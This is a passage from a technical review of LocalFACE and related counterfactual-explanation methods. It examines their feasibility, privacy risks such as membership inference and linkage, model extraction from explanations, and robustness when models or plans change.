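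The comparison favours FCx, because Markou and colleagues trained it on the same rules they used to score it. FACE's conditions function can also rule out a fall in age, and FACE scored above 70% on two other data sets. But FACE picks its targets from real cases, which guarantees that they are plausible, and nearly all of them still broke a basic rule on Folktables. This is good evidence that density alone doesn't ensure feasibility.

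FCx also infers a causal graph from the data and uses it as a softer constraint. In practice, the constraint encourages connected features to vary together and unconnected ones not to. It captures little about which feature affects which. FCx returns a single counterfactual without a path, so it doesn't solve the problem of order.

Naumann and Ntoutsi (2021), in *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation*, instead get the order of steps from explicit actions. In their example, someone who wants a higher salary could get a degree, move to the United States and become a developer. Doing these in that order takes 22.5 units of effort, while leaving the degree until last takes 27.5, because a degree makes the new job easier to get. Someone has to define the actions and their effects by hand. For intensive care, that would mean listing treatments, which LocalFACE's data doesn't include.

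Even with treatment records, the causal problem would be difficult. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies*, Simha, Ortholand and colleagues (2026) explain that past treatment affects a patient's condition, which then influences the next treatment. They used the newer MIMIC-IV database to simulate patients in 12-hour periods under different discharge rules, and estimated deaths within 90 days and length of stay. They also checked whether enough comparable patients had received the care each rule prescribes. Data density is useful for that check because it helps show which questions can be answered from the records. Estimating a rule's effect still requires the causal analysis, which assumes that the records include everything that influences both discharge and survival.

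### The missing comparisons

The preprint doesn't compare LocalFACE with FACE or any other method on these patients, measure the density along the paths, or report a study in which clinicians used or rated the paths. The abstract of the 2025 journal version doesn't mention any of these either.

The density measurement would be especially useful, because the average edge rule as printed favours sparser edges. Running FACE on the same cases would show whether LocalFACE's smaller graph leads to worse paths. Small and colleagues listed an assessment with intensive care clinicians as future work, and in October 2023 Campbell reported plans for clinical trials of the group's tools.

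The group did use real patient histories in a related method, *TraCE* (Clark, Small and colleagues, 2023), which scores each change in a patient's condition from -1 to 1, depending mainly on whether it goes towards or away from a target. For intensive care, the desirable targets were records of patients who were ready to go home, and the undesirable targets were records of patients who died. The average score was 0.0821 over 500 stays that ended in discharge to home and -0.0302 over 500 that ended in death. The difference is statistically significant, but the scores of the two groups overlap considerably.

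TraCE measures whether a patient is moving in a good direction, and Clark and colleagues left the feasibility of the path to future work. Histories like these could test LocalFACE more directly by showing whether real patients pass through the steps it proposes in the same order. Small and colleagues planned such a comparison, using paths that patients are known to have completed.

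## Privacy, model secrecy and robustness

In the preprint, Small and colleagues also claim that LocalFACE preserves privacy "by only leveraging data that it specifically requires" and keeps most of the model secret by making it transparent only in the regions the recourse needs. They add in the introduction that the path "does not rely directly on the model itself", so a new model should affect it less. The abstract of the 2025 journal version repeats the claims about privacy and secrecy.

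### Who sees which records

LocalFACE offers different levels of privacy against different parties. The bank or hospital already holds every record. The program that computes a path retrieves a few neighbours at a time and uses a small percentage of the data in total. The person who receives the path sees its steps.

The program reads less of the data than it would with FACE, but someone still has to build the search tree and the density estimate from the whole data set before the first query. If one organisation runs everything, it therefore has access to all the records anyway. If a hospital ran the tree and the density estimate itself and let an outside company's program query them, the company would see only a fraction of the records, but the preprint doesn't describe such an arrangement.

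The intermediate steps in LocalFACE are real people's records, so a rejected applicant could see a stranger's exact salary and debts, and would gain little from seeing them. Small and colleagues mention that the steps could be new points close to the data, but their algorithm uses existing records.

### What a released record gives away

Removing names doesn't prevent a linkage attack, in which someone recognises a record from details they already know and learns the rest. An applicant who knows a colleague's age, job and salary could find the matching step and learn the colleague's debts.

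Membership inference means trying to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, since having a record in an intensive care data set means having been in intensive care. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, tested an attacker who has no access to the model, only counterfactuals that other people received and a reference sample of 500 people from the same population. If the counterfactuals cluster unusually closely around a person's record, that record was probably in the training data.

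The table gives the area under the curve for a combination of such attacks, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect attack. The first method returns real training records. NICE copies features from a real record until the decision changes, and the other two methods adjust the person's own features.

| Data set (size) | Real records | NICE | DiCE, gradient | SCFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172) | 0.624 | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.694 |
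| HELOC (10,000) | 0.534 | 0.515 | 0.491 | 0.495 |
| Adult (48,842) | 0.509 | 0.514 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| ACS Income (199,665) | 0.510 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.513 |

Most of the leakage occurs in the smallest data set. Babaei and colleagues conclude that more realistic counterfactuals leak more, and the HELOC results fit this. But SCFE has the highest score in the table, on COMPAS, and none of its counterfactuals matched a training record, so avoiding real records does not guarantee privacy.

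These averages can also understate the danger of a method that releases real records, because they include people whose records never appeared in any counterfactual. If someone's full record appears on a path, an attacker who knows their details can recognise it without any statistics. Coarse features give some protection because several people can share the same values. On COMPAS, each real record that the first method returned matched about 3.5 training records on average. The intensive care data has 22 features, many of them precise measurements, so two patients would rarely have identical records.

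The applicant's data need protection too, since LocalFACE must know a person's position to search from it. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) shows how someone can find the nearest accepted record without revealing their own. Two servers hold copies of the accepted records and must not communicate. Suppose the applicant's value for a feature is 3. They pick a random number, say 5, and send 3 + 5 = 8 to one server and 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 to the other. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, so neither number alone reveals anything about the value. Each server returns disguised distances to its records, and the applicant combines both sets to find the nearest record. A second protocol then fetches that record without revealing which one it is.

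This hides the applicant completely, provided the servers don't collude. It still exposes the person whose record the applicant receives, and the basic version also reveals the distance to every other accepted record. Meel and colleagues reduce that leak in two further versions, one of which reveals only differences between distances.

### What a formal guarantee would require

Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing any one person's record hardly changes the probability of any output. Formally, a method $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $X$ and $X'$ that differ by one record and any set of outputs $S$,

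$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(X') \in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with LocalFACE's distance tolerance.)

LocalFACE can't meet this definition as long as it returns real records. Suppose a path includes a record unlike any other. LocalFACE returns that path with probability 1 when the record is in the data and 0 when it isn't, so $\delta$ would have to be 1, which gives no protection.

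StEP, the rival method from Hamer and colleagues, is easier to protect because it returns a direction instead of a record. It divides the data into clusters and, for each cluster $c$, adds up the directions from the person $x$ to the accepted cases $x'$:

$$d_c = \sum_{x' \in c,\; f(x') = 1} (x' - x)\, \alpha(\lVert x' - x \rVert)$$

The weight $\alpha$ normally falls with distance, so nearby cases count more. The person chooses one of the directions, makes some progress, and returns for new directions until the model accepts them.

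If $\alpha(z)$ is never more than $C/z$, no single record can shift the sum by more than $C$, and random noise of a suitable size hides whether any one record was included. For $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the standard result requires noise with a standard deviation of about $4.8C$ on each feature. (The printed theorem has $C^2$ in place of $C$, which gives too little noise when $C$ is below 1.) With 22 features, the noise has a typical length of about $23C$. If every weight is exactly $C/z$, a thousand accepted cases in roughly the same direction give a sum of nearly $1{,}000C$, which is much larger than the noise, while ten cases give at most $10C$, which is less than half of it. Privacy would therefore distort the sum most where there are few accepted cases.

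StEP's privacy guarantee has several gaps. Hamer and colleagues say that it may not hold once StEP clusters the data, because the clusters can reveal information, yet they recommend clustering to give people varied and realistic directions. The weights they suggest for keeping the path short, such as $1/z^2$, exceed the limit for very close cases. The proof also treats the model as fixed, although the model was trained on the same records. Privacy loss also accumulates, reaching $15\epsilon$ after five rounds of three directions each. Still, LocalFACE lacks even a partial proof like StEP's.

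### A successor to FACE without real records

*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* describes a successor to FACE, called DAACE, that uses the training data only to learn a density model and never uses training records as steps. A genetic algorithm then generates whole paths made of new points, and repeatedly recombines and alters the ones that best avoid sparse regions. BayesACE is the version that uses a Bayesian network, a graph of which variables depend on which, as its density model.

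On 15 synthetic data sets, DAACE with a neural density model found significantly better paths than FACE, measured by the accumulated density cost that FACE is designed to minimise. BayesACE did about as well as FACE overall. The comparison limited FACE to 1,000 randomly chosen records, which restricts the paths it can find. The best DAACE and BayesACE paths generally needed only one intermediate point.

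This approach avoids showing an applicant somebody else's record, but it offers no formal privacy guarantee, and the experiments don't include a privacy attack. The attacks that Babaei and colleagues used were designed for synthetic data and exploit models that fit their training records too closely, which a density model can also do.

### How much of the model a path reveals

One LocalFACE path reveals only a small part of the model, as counterfactual explanations generally do. A single-step explanation reveals less than a path because it shows one accepted point and no route.

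Someone could copy a model by combining many explanations. Meel and colleagues cite several methods for reconstructing a model from its counterfactuals, one of which relies on counterfactuals being close to the decision boundary. LocalFACE's safety margin helps against that method by keeping the target away from the boundary. However, the preprint's patient graphs show the model's score at every step. If one step scores 0.45 and the next 0.55, the boundary lies between two known points. An institution could hide the scores or limit each person's queries, but people could get around a query limit by pooling their paths. Small and colleagues didn't test how many paths it would take to copy a model.

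### When the model changes

The claim about model changes holds for the route but not for the target. The formulas that choose the steps use density and direction, so a new model doesn't change the route if the data stay the same. But the explore stage chose the target using the old model's scores. In the earlier loan example, the target scored 0.9. If the bank retrains its model and the new one scores the same target at 0.45, the applicant can follow every step and still not get the loan.

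LocalFACE's safety margin protects against small changes, but FACE can also require a confident prediction, and its edge weights don't depend on the model either. Any advantage LocalFACE has here would be over methods that follow the model's gradient rather than over FACE.

Small and colleagues write that their intensive care study demonstrates the claim, but they don't report changing the model after computing a path. They could have tested the claim with little extra work by taking the targets found with one of their 100 forests and checking how many of them the other 99 accepted.

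Long paths are more exposed to this problem because they take longer to complete. De Toni and colleagues showed in 2025 that even recourse designed to be robust can fail later if the statistical patterns behind the data change. LocalFACE puts steps in order but doesn't estimate how long each will take.

### When the person departs from the plan

People also rarely carry out a plan exactly. Someone who aims for a £4,000 raise may get £3,000. Asking for new advice after each step helps. Hamer and colleagues simulated this for StEP by adding random deviations up to half as long as each recommended step. Everyone in the test using logistic regression on the Credit Card Default dataset still reached an accepted point by at least one path. LocalFACE is also fast enough to rerun after every step, but it might then select a different target and waste some of the person's earlier effort.

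*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) instead presents ROSE, a method that accounts for mistakes when planning a path. ROSE assumes that the result of each action falls near the intended one and is more likely to fall where data are dense. It also assumes that larger actions produce larger errors and that errors accumulate along the path.

ROSE treats the task as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Each action aims to change one feature. A reinforcement learning program tries sequences of actions and gets a large reward for reaching a point that the model accepts, if more than 75% of the simulated imperfect attempts also succeed. Otherwise, it gets a small reward that rises with the model's score, which guides it towards acceptance.

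The researchers compared two versions of ROSE with seven other methods, using a neural network as the decision model. They simulated each plan 1,000 times with accumulating errors. The table shows how often people with a plan were still rejected and, in brackets, the share of people for whom each method found a plan. ROSE in the table refers to the version that plans for accumulating errors.

| Method | German Credit | Adult | COMPAS |
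|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 75% (100%) | 68% (100%) | 67% (100%) |
| DiCE | 32% (100%) | 45% (100%) | 31% (100%) |
| FASTAR | 51% (93%) | 51% (100%) | 5% (100%) |
| CROCO | 25% (49%) | 26% (99%) | 5% (100%) |
| ROSE | 23% (71%) | 4% (100%) | 1% (100%) |

ROSE clearly does best on Adult. The result on German Credit is less clear, because ROSE found no plan for 29% of people. If the failure rates cover only people with a plan, about 55% of all people would succeed with ROSE (0.71 × 0.77), against 68% with DiCE. But DiCE's plans are much more demanding, changing about eight features on average, compared with two for ROSE.

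This test favours ROSE because it uses the same pattern of errors that ROSE trains on, and no real people carried out the plans. Xuan and colleagues didn't include FACE or LocalFACE, but their results suggest that a path can fail often if its design ignores errors. LocalFACE accounts for errors only through the margin at the target.

### Keeping other options open

A person may also have to abandon a plan halfway. In *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, Sokol, Small and Xuan (2025) argue that people should be able to compare paths by the alternatives each path leaves open. Taking a full-time job, for instance, may rule out going to university. They call the collection of all possible paths the "explanatory multiverse".

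They measure this with "opportunity potential", the share of the path to one target that also brings the person closer to another. For straight paths $z_a$ and $z_b$ from the same starting point, it is

$$\frac{z_a \cdot z_b}{z_a \cdot z_a}$$

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. (The printed formula has a stray minus sign.) Suppose target A is a salary £16,000 higher, or (4, 0) in the units of the earlier loan example. Target B is a salary £8,000 higher and £8,000 less debt, or (2, 2). On the way to A, only the first half of the journey also brings the applicant closer to B, so the value is 8/16 = 0.5. The whole journey to B brings them closer to A, which gives 8/8 = 1. An applicant who is unsure should start towards B.

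Their program, FACELIFT, builds a nearest-neighbour graph as FACE does, takes the 5 or 10 closest targets and picks the one with the highest opportunity potential. With 5 candidates, the average opportunity potential was 0.61 on German Credit and 0.82 on Adult, compared with 0.31 and 0.30 for FACE. The targets were 11% and 3% farther away, respectively.

FACELIFT selects for the quantity the test measures, so its higher score is unsurprising. The comparison was also uneven because FACE's alternative targets had to be at least one unit apart, while FACELIFT's were its lower-ranked candidates. If those lie close together, one path can easily approach all of them. Sokol and colleagues didn't test whether people who had to change plans did better.

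LocalFACE returns one target and one path, so it can't make this comparison without further searches. Each extra search would give the program access to more records, and showing the applicant the alternatives would reveal more of other people's data.
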